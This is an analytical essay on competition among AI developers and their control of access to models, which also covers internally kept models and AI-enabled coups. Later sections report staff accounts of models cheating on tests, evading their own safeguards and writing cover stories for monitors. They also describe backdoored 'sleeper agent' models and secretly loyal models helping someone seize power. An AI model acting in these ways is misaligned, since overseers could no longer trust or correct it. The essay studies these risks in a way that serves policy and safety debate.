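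Mozilla's data can also support the opposite forecast, that open models will catch up. Mozilla estimates that the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would gain 1/3.9 − 1/5.5, or about 0.075 doublings a month, and close the 0.8-doubling gap in about eleven months. Doubleword's failed prediction is a good reason not to count on this forecast.

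The amount of computing a user can afford may matter as much as the lag. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* summarises a Lyptus Research study in which open models were 5.7 months behind. Hacking ability doubled in the same period, so the gap was twofold. But when the researchers let OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex use ten million tokens on a task instead of two million, it could manage tasks of 10.5 hours instead of 3.1, a more than threefold increase. A well-funded user of an older model might therefore outdo a poor user of a newer one, although Lyptus' figures don't show whether open models gain as much from a larger budget.

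The formula also treats ability as one smooth quantity. In the US and UK government tests, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, while the best closed models often did. A model a few months behind was therefore no use to somebody who needed to test that kind of attack. Citing data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests of task length greatly overstate what models can do in real work, which is messier than a benchmark. His criticism applies to closed models as much as open ones, so it casts more doubt on the task lengths than on who is ahead.

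Most comparisons assume that users rely on someone else to run the open model, because few have enough chips for the largest ones. According to Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on Artificial Analysis' index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Users who run their own copy so that nobody else can switch it off are therefore much more than four months behind.

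### Chips, training costs and customers

The supply of computing power is more concentrated than the supply of models. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines used to print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers buy. Many developers then rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which together received roughly 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. That spending includes a lot of computing unrelated to AI, so the share is only a rough guide to who controls the computing power for AI.

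Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the main constraint on Chinese developers is access to advanced chips and memory. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but this does not make up for the shortage of chips and memory. Having fewer staff is less of an obstacle, since DeepSeek was competing with Anthropic at the end of 2025 with about a twentieth as many employees.

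Open models' share of use depends heavily on what one counts. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends developers' requests to hundreds of models, eight of the ten most used models in August were open-weight, measured by tokens, but the Linux Foundation reported that closed models took nearly all the revenue there. Open models cost much less per token, and the revenue figure covers May to September 2025, before the strongest of them came out. OpenRouter also attracts developers who shop around, and its figures exclude everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly. A survey for Mozilla, described in Infobae's *Los modelos de IA abiertos quedan a tres puntos de los cerrados* (2026), is probably more representative of developers. It found that 79% used open models, but only 51% had put one into a finished product, compared with 63% for closed models.

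### Does the market tend towards a few firms?

Economic Policy's *AI monopolies* summarises why the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra think large AI developers have an advantage over smaller ones and newcomers. A developer has to pay for training before it has any customers, while serving one more customer costs comparatively little. If a model costs $3 billion to train, a company with 30 million customers needs $100 from each to recover the cost, and a company with 3 million needs $1,000. The larger company can charge less, win more customers and afford a better model next time. Latecomers also struggle to get data, since many websites now block AI companies from collecting their text. Korinek and Vipra expect AI developers to merge with suppliers of chips and data and with makers of consumer products, which would make it even harder for newcomers to compete.

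When they wrote, estimates put the cost of training Google's Gemini at $650 million, and the cost of leading models was doubling every six months. Six doublings in three years would bring the cost of one model to more than $40 billion. Konwinski's estimate for 2026 is in the billions, so costs have probably grown more slowly, but they are still far more than a university or an ordinary startup can afford.

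So far the market has not narrowed to one or two firms. Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 third in the world in July, and by mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. These four American companies and Google are at or near the frontier, and Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are a few months behind. Prices have fallen, as one would expect with real competition. According to the French summary of Mozilla's report, running a model of GPT-4's quality cost $20 per million tokens three years ago and now costs about $0.40.

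These facts are compatible with Korinek and Vipra's argument about costs, because most of the competitors had another source of money. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which points out that Google and Meta can pay for models out of advertising, Nvidia gains by selling chips, and Alibaba uses its models to attract customers to its cloud. A Chinese state fund of about $8 billion supports several of the open-weight developers. A giant company or a startup with a rich backer can therefore enter the market, but a backer can lose interest. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but not those of its newer Muse Spark, and Moonshot AI attached stricter terms to Kimi K3 than to Kimi K2.

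Korinek and Vipra propose rules against discrimination, like those for electricity, if a few private suppliers come to control an essential service. Such rules are less urgent for ordinary customers while five suppliers are competing. The rules would matter more if the leading companies began to widen their lead over everyone else.

### When an older model is good enough

For work with a fixed standard, a model that meets the standard is good enough, even if a better one exists. RedMonk suggests that closed models became truly useful for programming and similar work in November 2025, and that open models reached the same level between April and July 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that hardly anyone did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 model in 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic its money. The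 delivery company DoorDash gives routine tasks to Kimi and harder ones to Fable. On security tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

An older model is a worse substitute for the newest one on jobs that would take an expert more than about eight hours, and on work with very long documents or specialised professional knowledge, where Fable 5 had its largest advantages over Kimi K3. It may be no substitute when the user needs to beat someone else. For example, a mathematician who wants to be the first to prove a theorem gains little from a model that rivals had half a year ago.

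Defenders of computer systems are in much the same position. If they patch half of their remaining flaws every four months and attackers get an equivalent model after four to seven months, 30% to 50% of the flaws will still be open. Some attacks do not require the newest model. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes in six consecutive Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

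For a security tester who has been refused full access to closed models, an open model several months behind may be the most capable one available, though it still can't do everything that approved testers' models can. The published lags compare open models with closed ones working at full strength, but the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused nearly all advanced security requests. GLM-5.3, an open model, refused none of the tasks in Irregular's 13 simulated attacks and completed three of them at least once.

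## Whether companies have used control of access for their own advantage

The longer a company's models stay ahead of freely available ones, the more it matters that the company refuses people access only for good reasons. Decisions about access often serve both safety and the company's business, so the company's stated reason is weak evidence of its motive. Better evidence includes who lost access, what the company stood to gain, how much warning it gave and whether it later reversed the decision.

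### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it openly passed requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. If a user seemed to be developing a frontier language model, for example by building the infrastructure to train one or designing AI chips, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer worse without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, by Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, preserves the original wording of this policy from the system card, the safety document Anthropic published with the model.

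Anthropic could do this by rewriting the request before it reached the model, by adding a steering vector (a set of numbers that pushes the model's behaviour in a chosen direction) to the model's internal calculations, or by adjusting a small part of the model's weights. The user would see an ordinary reply in all three cases.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a safety reason for limiting this work. The company feared speeding up other developers, whose models might be as dangerous as its own but lack comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how severe the risk was. Its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it wanted a technical limit to stop people who ignored them.

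*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. But if one user in a thousand did this kind of work, and used Fable as much as everyone else, 0.03% of all traffic would be 30% of theirs.

Researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own project to build an AI scientist, thought concentrating these capabilities would slow science. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis said Fable was degrading its work on running AI models efficiently. Outsiders could not check that claim, because a deliberately weakened answer looks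 much like an ordinary mistake.

Anthropic backed down and apologised on 10 June. It said that from that week flagged requests would visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8, while programs using the API would get a refusal with a reason. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company said it had hidden the limits so that it could release Fable quickly with few false alarms.

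Hiding the block has a real engineering advantage. People who see a refusal can reword the request until it gets through, so a visible block has to catch many disguised versions and will catch more innocent work too. A hidden block gives them nothing to test against, so the company can aim it more narrowly. But hiding the block also shifted the harm from its errors onto innocent users. A researcher who is wrongly refused can try another model, while one who gets a deliberately poor answer may waste a week on it or publish a false result.

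Critics also worried that hidden limits could distort independent tests, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable visibly refused some test questions, including 9% of those in a hard exam for AI models. Fable ranked at or near the top if Opus answered the refused questions, but much lower if testers counted refusals as failures. Testers could choose between these methods only because they knew which questions Fable had refused.

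### The restriction that Anthropic kept

The critics objected both to Anthropic's limits on AI research and to its hiding them. Anthropic addressed only the secrecy. Willison welcomed that change but wanted the company to drop the restriction too. The restriction was still in force in September for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the affected work as a narrow set of tasks, including infrastructure for training a model on many machines, the design of AI chips, and low-level code for certain non-standard chips.

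Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* now gives programmers a more commercial explanation for the restriction. It says a request in this category could help someone develop competing AI models, which the company's commercial terms restrict. The system card calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards" in one heading. Both phrases show that Anthropic also saw the restriction as a limit on competitors, though they don't disprove the safety reason.

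When Anthropic blocks a request before the model has produced any output, it charges the customer if it blocked the request as frontier AI development, but not if it blocked it as a cybersecurity risk. Anthropic says that the charge discourages people from probing its safeguards on a large scale, and that it applies only where false alarms are rare. However, Anthropic measures the rate of false alarms itself, and it also charges researchers whom it blocks by mistake.

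The safety argument for the restriction depends on how much Fable could speed up AI development. Anthropic reported in the system card that the underlying model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, and that AI had not led to a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. A smaller speedup could still be dangerous if a developer were careless, but these findings make it harder to argue that the danger was urgent enough to justify hidden limits.

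Jeremy Howard warned in 2023 that insiders would keep the full model for themselves. In a later post quoted by Fortune (2026), he proposed that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access to it. A competitor could still use the model to build a better one, so this rule would not stop the frontier from advancing, although Howard thought it would by definition. But his proposal draws attention to the fact that Anthropic limited only outsiders, while its own staff were using the same underlying model for AI research, including work on steering vectors. To justify this, Anthropic has to assume that it is more careful than outsiders are, and it is not a neutral judge of that.

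There may also have been an ordinary business reason. One suggestion, posted with *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* on the forum LessWrong, is that Anthropic had trained the model on internal documents and worried that it would reveal trade secrets. That is speculation, but if it is true, the restriction would be a normal way to protect the company's property rather than a public safety measure.

In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert suggests a narrower restriction, under which Anthropic would verify the identity of academics and nonprofit researchers and give them access without these safeguards. Anthropic's help page mentions possible wider access for cyberdefence and biology but not for AI research. The company invites people who keep getting blocked to send feedback. Lambert would benefit from his proposal, but it is close to what Anthropic already does for security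 testers, whose work is arguably more dangerous.

### Windsurf, OpenAI and Chinese-owned firms

Anthropic had begun cutting off competitors a year earlier. In spring 2025 news organisations reported that OpenAI was going to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding tool that relied heavily on Claude. On 3 June Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had given Windsurf less than five days' notice before removing nearly all of its direct access to the Claude 3 models. He said Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity.

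Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that the company was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting customers. Neither reason concerned safety. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, Cognition bought the company instead, and Anthropic restored access. This sequence makes it fairly clear that Anthropic cut off access because it expected OpenAI to own Windsurf. In the meantime, developers who used Windsurf had lost a model because of a deal they had no part in.

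Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models at the end of July 2025. It said that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. Hannah Wong, speaking for OpenAI, said that companies routinely evaluate one another's models, and called the decision disappointing because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The public statements don't show how much of OpenAI's use was for evaluation and how much was for building its own products, so the alleged breach is unproven. But Anthropic's exception for safety tests separates a use that might protect the public from one that mainly helps a competitor.

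In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies from using Claude if they are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in countries where it doesn't sell Claude, such as China. Anthropic had never officially sold Claude in China, but until then a Chinese company could use it through a foreign subsidiary, such as one in Singapore. Anthropic said that Chinese law could force such firms to share data with the intelligence services, and that the firms could use Claude to help the Chinese military or to train competing models.

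This ban probably hurt Anthropic as well as its competitors. An Anthropic executive estimated the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. This loss makes the security explanation more credible, though a company might also give up that much to slow down competitors. The rule is crude, since it covers a Chinese-owned retailer that has never trained a model but not a laboratory that is 49% Chinese-owned.

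The ban cut off firms that obeyed it but did little to stop the people Anthropic was most worried about. In February 2026 the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to copy its skills. The Next Web also describes resellers who offer Chinese developers access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the list price.

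### OpenAI's decision to drop Cursor

OpenAI faced a similar choice when SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, bought the coding tool Cursor. The $60 billion purchase closed on 14 August 2026, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. It also withheld its next model, Astra, from Cursor.

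OpenAI says in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would obey its terms. It says that Twitter broke a contract with it after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Sworn testimony is better evidence than the usual unexplained reference to a breach, because outsiders can look it up. But the testimony concerns xAI's conduct, and OpenAI does not accuse Cursor, its customer for nearly four years, of any wrongdoing.

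The decision also helps OpenAI compete. Cursor is a rival to OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex, and had already begun offering Grok 4.5, a model it released with SpaceX's AI division. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have been fighting for years. The contract partly explains the timing, because it let OpenAI cancel only within a limited period after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days.

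Anthropic restricted Windsurf's access when OpenAI tried to buy Windsurf, but it did not cut Cursor off. The market research firm IDC (2026) plausibly suggests that Anthropic wanted to keep its access to SpaceX's computing power. No public document confirms this, but if it is right, Anthropic's treatment of a coding tool depends on how much it needs the tool's new owner.

Customers have little legal protection when a provider drops them. Europe's cloud rules make it easier for customers to leave a provider but do not protect them from being cut off (The Next Web, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, 2026).

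### Terms against building competing models

These disputes often involve a standard clause in companies' terms. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's version, which bans using its services to develop competing products, including by training AI models. OpenAI and Google have similar terms, and OpenAI says xAI does too.

Open-weight developers have tried the same thing. When Meta published Llama 2 in 2023, its licence forbade people to use the model or its answers to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped that ban a year later with Llama 3.1, but required developers who trained a model on Llama's answers to start the model's name with "Llama". Meta gave up less by dropping the ban than a company that sells hosted access would, because Meta could hardly have enforced it on downloaded copies.

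Such clauses are a reasonable defence against cheap copying, but Anthropic's covers much more. The company now sells coding and security tools, so many of its customers make competing products, and every new Anthropic product turns more of them into competitors. One person in the same discussion joked about using Claude to help train a Llama model and hoping Anthropic wouldn't find out.

Anthropic sold Claude to Cursor and Windsurf for years, so it clearly tolerates a lot of conduct that could count as a breach of its terms. This is convenient for customers, but it also means the company can often find a breach when it wants to drop one of them.

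### Early access and criticism

Companies also give some people access to a model before others. Anthropic's choice of Glasswing partners affected who could defend their software, and early access for reviewers and artists affects what the public hears about a model.

In November 2024, a group of artists testing Sora, OpenAI's video generator, protested by publishing a way for anyone to use it. They said that OpenAI was using hundreds of artists for unpaid testing and publicity, and that it had to approve each video before they could share it. OpenAI said that participation was voluntary and that artists did not have to give feedback. It suspended all access to the test after a few hours. A company that must approve what testers show the public can hold back unflattering results, though it may never do so.

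The film artist Reid Southen said that Midjourney banned him from its image generator after he published results showing that it could produce near copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney's motive is unproven, but the ban made it harder for him to continue the tests.

There is much less evidence that companies developing the leading language models use early access to reward friendly reviewers or punish critics. Willison (2026) wrote that he had no early access to Fable 5, but he still published a detailed review after about five and a half hours of testing. There is no evidence that Anthropic left him out because of his writing. Lambert and Howard harshly criticised the company in June, and neither is known to have lost access as a result.

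Self-censorship would be hard to detect, because reviewers who soften a judgement to keep their early access rarely say so. Researchers could compare what people with and without early access write about the same model, but a difference might only mean that companies invite people who already like their products.

### When safety and profit conflict

| Decision | Stated reason | Advantage to the company | Notice | Reversed? |
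|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Windsurf, June 2025 | Computing power for lasting customers; no wish to supply OpenAI | Weakened a product that OpenAI planned to buy | Under five days | Yes, after the sale to OpenAI failed |
| Anthropic cuts off OpenAI, July 2025 | Breach of terms | Denied a rival its coding tools | None known | No, but safety tests and benchmarking could continue |
| Anthropic bars Chinese-owned firms, September 2025 | National security and copying | Hindered competitors, at a cost in revenue | None; immediate effect | No |
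| Anthropic limits AI research on Fable 5, June 2026 | Risk of speeding up less careful developers | Hindered competitors | In the system card, but not to users as it happened | Only the secrecy |
| OpenAI drops Cursor, August 2026 | Doubts that SpaceX would obey its terms | Weakened a rival to Codex | 76 days | Not by early September |

Every decision in the table hurt a competitor or its suppliers, though some may have been justified. OpenAI had some reason to distrust Musk's companies, and a Chinese laboratory could use Claude to build a dangerous model. But a company that cared only about profit might well have made the same choices, so they are weak evidence of whether Anthropic or OpenAI would put safety first when doing so lost them money.

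A restriction is stronger evidence that a company is committed to safety if a purely selfish company would probably not have imposed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company committed to safety would restrict a certain use 90% of the time and a selfish one 30% of the time. Seeing the restriction then triples the odds that the company is committed to safety, because 0.9/0.3 = 3. If the selfish company would also restrict that use 90% of the time, the odds don't change.

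By this test, the limits on biology are the best evidence in Anthropic's favour. They block so much that the company does not recommend Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research or drug development. The news site Silicon Canals called this an immediate commercial problem, since Anthropic was trying to win biotech and healthcare customers who could go to its competitors. Anthropic also had a specific safety reason for the limits, as its tests suggested that, without safeguards, the model could help expert teams develop new biological weapons.

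Even a selfish company might have imposed some limits, because a biological attack carried out with its model could ruin it. Anthropic has since recovered some of the lost business by selling Mythos to approved life scientists. But it could have chosen narrower limits and kept more customers, as it did for AI research, where the hidden version affected very few people.

OpenAI delayed Astra after safety tests, which also postponed revenue. Anthropic refused to remove its last two restrictions for the Pentagon, putting its contract there at risk. Both companies accepted a likely loss before they could know the outcome. These decisions count against the view that safety is only ever a pretext, though they don't excuse the treatment of Windsurf.

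This record contains only decisions that became public, and those may not be typical. Windsurf's well-known chief executive could complain to a large audience, but a three-person startup that loses its account probably can't. Outsiders learned of the hidden limits on Fable because Anthropic described them in its system card. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* includes the remark that a company could easily degrade answers without mentioning it anywhere, though it would suffer far more if an employee exposed it. Anthropic made four of the five decisions in the table, perhaps because it restricts competitors more readily than other companies do, or partly because it disclosed more. Google made none, but that is only weak evidence that it behaves better.

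## Models kept for internal use and the risk of a seizure of power

When OpenAI decided to drop Cursor, Cursor knew what it was about to lose and could complain. When a developer keeps a model for its own work, outsiders have much less to object to. They can't apply for access or test the model for hidden limits, and they have no refusal to appeal against. An unannounced model is the strongest form of exclusive access, because even regulators may not know that there is a decision to question.

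Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, studied the internal use of models in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and others. The paper points out that most safety rules apply when a company releases a model, although the company can benefit from it earlier by using it for AI research. It warns that a model with aims its developers did not intend might tamper with the training of its successors, and that a company could gain so much power in private that democratic institutions would notice too late to check it. It recommends that companies extend their safety policies to internal use and tell selected government agencies about that use.

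### Model 2 and its successors

One well-documented case is Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* in August 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, staff were using it heavily for programming, work by AI agents and generating data, and Anthropic had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains and never intends to release. Some coverage, such as Xataka's *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos*, presented the model as too powerful for the public, but Anthropic did not give that reason.

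Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 depended on the task. It led by 1.5 points, or about a month of progress, on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. On a test of how well a model can substitute for the company's researchers, it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3%. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates Model 2's capabilities because Anthropic had little reason to teach it skills that only customers need.

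Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before wide internal use and found it no worse behaved than Mythos 5. But Xataka notes that the company did not run its full set of tests, because it planned no release. Model 2 was meanwhile helping to write Anthropic's software, so this was the gap in testing that Apollo had warned about.

By autumn Anthropic had trained two more models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, which summarises an 11-week investigation by METR. Model 3 was finished in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them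 down by 19%.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 is more reliable, because it draws on test scores. Those scores include unreleased models, and Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration is clear only if those models are counted. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Without Anthropic's cooperation, outsiders would therefore have had a poor idea of how fast the technology was improving.

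### What worries staff at Anthropic and OpenAI

In a November 2026 Axios report on staff who doubt that their companies can safely release their best models, Mills described two technical problems, which *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarises more fully. First, developers reward models in training for passing tests, and a more capable model gets better at passing them by cheating, which can include getting around its own safeguards. Second, developers read a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a cover story for the people monitoring them.

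This evidence is second-hand. The sources are anonymous, worried employees are more likely than others to talk to a journalist, and two dozen people are a small part of either company's staff. But neither company disputed the account in its published reply. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Some insiders want companies to stop training new models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a milder option, in which companies would offer business, scientific and mathematical applications instead of the full models. Customers would get some of the benefit, but the developer would decide which problems the models work on.

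On 30 November, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company also delayed the full internal deployment of one model. The pause may be wise, but staff keep the internal models they already use while the public waits for new ones.

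### Commercial reasons to withhold a model

A company may also withhold a model because it can earn more that way. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that the best strategy depends on the size of a developer's lead. A developer with a long lead should sell access at a high markup. If no developer has a lead, competition will push down the price of access, so developers should sell finished products instead. A developer with a narrow lead may do best to keep its strongest model and use it to build products that competitors can't match with older models.

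Withholding a model stops rivals from distilling it. It also spares the company the work of preparing a release, as Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on AI, notes in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*. The company would have to build misuse filters, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners, consult its lawyers and teach the model skills such as making slides, none of which helps its researchers. Patel also expects each new release to threaten more jobs, so companies may prefer to avoid the public reaction.

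Companies also have strong reasons to keep selling their best models. Withholding them would probably destroy much of the revenue from API customers, and Anthropic's shareholders would soon notice, since it became a publicly traded company in November. Both companies still sold very strong models that month. OpenAI's Sam Altman has rejected hoarding, telling an interviewer that "concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing", according to Big Technology. His statement is welcome, but it doesn't bind OpenAI if the incentives change.

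### From exclusive access to political power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, is the fullest account of how such a company, or a government, could use its models to take power. It starts from the fact that nobody can seize or hold a country alone. Anyone who tries needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and any of them may refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, parliament voted the decree down within hours. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that he had been ordered to drag lawmakers out of parliament and had not carried out the order.

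The fewer people a plot needs, the more likely it is to stay secret. If a plot needs *n* people, and each has an independent chance *p* of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, a plot that needs 500 people has about a 0.7% chance of staying secret, while one that needs ten has about a 90% chance.

Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs to seize power. If AI systems can do the work of officials, engineers and eventually soldiers, a leader no longer has to persuade those people. A thousand copies of one model would not provide the same protection as a thousand people, because the copies would probably all respond to an order in the same way.

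So far, this step has happened only in part, and mostly inside the AI companies. Claude writes most of the code that goes into Anthropic's products, but The Indian Express reports that METR found human researchers still control the work. Patel says that AI has not yet fully automated any white-collar job. No government could replace most of its officials or soldiers with AI today, so the central step in the argument remains a forecast.

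A leader could then openly train the AI workers to follow his orders. He could also give a model a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally until it has a chance to help him. If an army or a government agency adopted the model, he would have agents inside that institution. The model might also pass its secret loyalty on to successors it helped to build.

No one has shown that a company has trained a hidden loyalty into a model, but researchers have demonstrated part of the technique. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Developers can therefore plant a simple trigger, but a loyalty that could recognise a political opportunity, act on it skilfully and escape detection for years is still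 speculative.

A milder kind of deference has already appeared in a public model. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. There is no evidence that anyone intended this, and xAI changed the model. But users noticed only because they could use Grok and see what it searched for.

The last step is that a few people may have exclusive abilities, such as planning, hacking or weapons design far beyond that of anyone who might stop them. Such abilities exist, and Mythos Preview's hacking skills were one example, but none has come close to being enough to overcome a state. When a developer is only a few months ahead, rivals and governments have models that are nearly as good. That would change if progress became so fast that a few months made an enormous difference in ability.

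The Forethought paper warns about heads of state and military officials as much as company executives. A president who already commands an army would need less help from AI than a chief executive would, and could present the takeover as an emergency measure. In 2026 the US government switched off two of Anthropic's models by sending a letter, which suggests that a company would find it very hard to overpower the state it operates in. Giving officials exclusive access would therefore not remove the danger, and those officials might be the people best placed to misuse the models.

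A coup of this kind seems unlikely soon. Software alone can't occupy a parliament, five American developers are near the frontier and would oppose a competitor's coup, and companies leak, as the Axios report shows. These protections are weaker in the long term, because robots may improve, one company may pull ahead, and a company that replaces its staff with AI will have fewer people who could leak.

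### Amodei's waiting period

A dispute that began in late 2026 stems from the fear that one company could suddenly pull ahead. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to make models more capable more slowly. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and slower progress at the frontier.

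The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. An agency could extend the wait substantially. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's further proposal that the government should be able to block internal training or use that poses an unacceptable risk to the public, under a defined procedure. Such a law would regulate a company's internal activities more than most proposals in this debate, which concentrate on models that outsiders can use.

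Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to fix over 18,000 security issues.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would total 84 days. The real delay could be shorter, presumably because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. Lifland, whose group forecasts AI progress, estimates that the 14-day rule would postpone the full automation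 of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months, while the delayed training run would postpone it by only two or three days.

These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the waiting period has more effect per day than the delay in training. They also assume that the rule covers every small improvement. A rule that covered only "significantly" better models would tempt companies to make many small updates, each just below the threshold.

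### Patel's 90 days of public use

A waiting period would slow internal use of a model, but the public would learn nothing about the model from it. On 2 December Patel therefore proposed an amendment that would bar companies from using a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use the existing model for at least 90 days. He thinks this would expose faults in the model's behaviour, alert governments to what AI can do, weaken the race between companies and prevent a dangerous concentration of power in the leading one.

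The rule would have changed Anthropic's work considerably. If the company had released Model 2 in mid-July, its staff could not have used it to develop successors until mid-October. By then, Model 3 was complete and Model 4 was complete or nearly complete. A 14-day wait would have ended around the start of August.

Patel would let companies add safeguards before releasing a model, and the public version could even refuse to do frontier AI research. Under his plan, Anthropic could have used Mythos for that research as long as the public had Fable. This answers much of the worry that releases would help criminals and foreign rivals. But it would also leave insiders with exclusive use of some of the abilities most useful for taking power, including hacking and AI research. The public would learn that a model existed and roughly how good it was, but could not do everything its owners could do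 with it.

The law would also need to define public use, or a company could comply by charging $10,000 per question. Under Patel's rule, officials who delayed a model's release would also delay its internal use. An administration that disliked a company could then hold back that company's research through an informal request, like the one that limited GPT-5.6, unless the law let the company challenge it.

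### Is a model too dangerous for the public too dangerous to build its successor?

Patel defends his proposal on safety grounds. He says a company that does not trust a model enough to let the public use it should not trust it to build the next model, which is a far more dangerous job. He compares using the model this way to leaving a pit bull at home with a baby because it is too dangerous to take to the park.

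The comparison works well if the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. A model that cheats on tests or hides its reasoning can do more damage inside the company, where it may be able to reach training data, security systems and the code for future models. Anthropic appears to agree, arguing in its risk report that catastrophic harm from misbehaving models is more likely to come from its own use of them than from customers' use.

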